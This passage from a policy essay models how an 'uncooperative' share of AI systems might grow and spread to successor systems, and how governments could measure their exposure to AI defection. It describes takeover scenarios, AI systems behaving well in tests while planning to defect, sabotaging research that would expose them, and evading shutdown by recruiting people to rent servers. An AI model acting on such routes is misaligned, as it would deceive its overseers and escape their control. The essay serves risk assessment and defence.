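The model starts with an uncooperative share of 5%. Johnston estimated that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of cases and catch about half of it. He also assumed that they have fixes for about 28% of all misbehaviour. In simplified form, the uncooperative share of new production is

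**(1 − f)(L + kq) / F**

where f is the fraction that fixes cover, L is leakage, k is the relative strength of self-propagation, q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, and F is total production, all measured relative to the present amount of AI labour.

At the start, human labour counts for five times as much as AI labour. L is then about 0.37, kq is 0.05 and F is 5.9, so about 5% of new production is uncooperative and the share stays level. If AI labour grew until human labour hardly mattered, with everything else unchanged, L would fall to 0.06 and F to 0.98. About 8% of new production would then be uncooperative, and the share would rise, because humans would no longer dilute the uncooperative systems' influence on their successors.

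In the central projection, the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, and settles at about 25%. When Johnston varied the uncertain estimates, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below 10%. Tripling monitoring effort relative to total investment in AI development would keep the central projection below 10%.

He calls 10% the "high risk" line, but nothing in the model makes it a point of no return. He says he fixed it "somewhat arbitrarily" and that its exact level is not especially meaningful. The line partly marks where the model stops being reliable, because a large uncooperative pool might start to fight the cooperative one, which the equations leave out.

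The 25% also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston describes his predictions as "not at all robust". If uncooperative work propagated itself 3–4% more effectively, the model would end in a full takeover. The central projection also assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, though very little of it does today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%.

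The minister therefore can't use 25% as her value for c. Uncooperative work includes cheating and carelessness that serve no common plan, and the 25% is a share of tasks, not of systems. But the model suggests that a limit on delegation could become unsafe even if no one exceeds it. If a stays at 30% and m at 50% while c grows from 10% to 40%, the product rises from 1.5% to 6%.

### A low number, a high number or none

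People who expect a low threshold, perhaps a few per cent, can point out that defectors choose when and where to act. AI systems are most useful where information and orders come together, so governments will tend to put them in positions that everything else depends on. An attacker can also reduce the opposing force by exploiting the shared software flaws that Forethought warns about. And in many successful coups, most of the army did nothing. The weakness of this view is that its best examples are coups that succeeded, and small factions also fail. People may also be less willing to stand aside for machines than for a human officer.

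The argument for a high threshold, closer to half, is partly that the factors multiply. Even if AI systems ran 60% of the time-critical capacity, c and m of 50% each would reduce the loss to 15%. Gaddafi's forces were still advancing after he had lost at least that share of his army. People also have off-switches and backups for AI systems, which no ruler had for his soldiers.

Johnston adds that if a small minority of hostile systems can sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research, they will find it hard to prevent a discovery that would expose them, even if they choose the best piece to sabotage. That is plausible for research, where other teams can often find the same result, but less convincing for an air-defence network, where a single failure at the right moment could be enough. Karnofsky also doubts that people could rely on shutting down the servers, because he thinks a large population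 of AI systems would find some that were safe from shutdown, for example by recruiting people to rent them.

Others would say that no number is usable, because t is not a fixed property of a country. It depends on how many people stand aside, which depends on what they expect of each other, and those expectations can change suddenly. A published limit could also mislead a government, which might cap AI at 10% of its military work and feel safe while putting that 10% in its communications network. Chenoweth's 3.5% rule had a similar problem, because campaigners could reach 3.5% without the organisation that had made the number meaningful.

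This last view is the most convincing about a single figure for a whole country, but less convincing about particular services. Power grid operators can find out which stations depend on which software, how long the reserves last and how much supply the grid can lose before it fails. For a service like this, t is mostly an engineering question, and officers' expectations hardly affect it.

### What the minister would need to measure

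Suppose the minister knows a is 30%, but c and m could each be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The product could then be as low as 0.3% or as high as 24%, so she would learn almost nothing from it. If a drill showed that people could replace 95% of the work in time, m would be 5%, and the product could not exceed 1.5% even if every copy defected. That is below the lowest value of t in the table of cases, so she would not need to know c, as long as she had counted everything that depended on the AI systems.

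This makes m the best quantity to measure first. Staff could switch off a model without warning and time how long they take to restore each service, first by hand and then with another supplier's model. They would need results for several deadlines, such as an hour, a day and a month. The drill should also remove the code and tools that the model had supplied, since these might fail with it.

To estimate *a*, a government needs an inventory of which model runs which service and what else would stop without it. The Pentagon has started this by ordering contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, but it would need the same information about every AI supplier.

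The value of c is much harder to estimate, because systems that planned to defect would have reason to behave well in tests. Researchers can at least test many copies and several companies' models together, with the same trigger. EleutherAI also proposes keeping old models and records of their work, and retesting the models with newer methods. Successive reports from Anthropic show that newer tests tend to find more misbehaviour in the same model. If new tests eventually stopped finding more, researchers could estimate how much the original tests had missed. That estimate would come late, and a system that waited for one good opportunity might still go undetected in every test.

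Exercises could be used to estimate t by removing capacity bit by bit until a service failed, starting with the points that most other services depend on. No exercise can show how many officers and officials would stand aside in a real crisis, because they would know it was an exercise.
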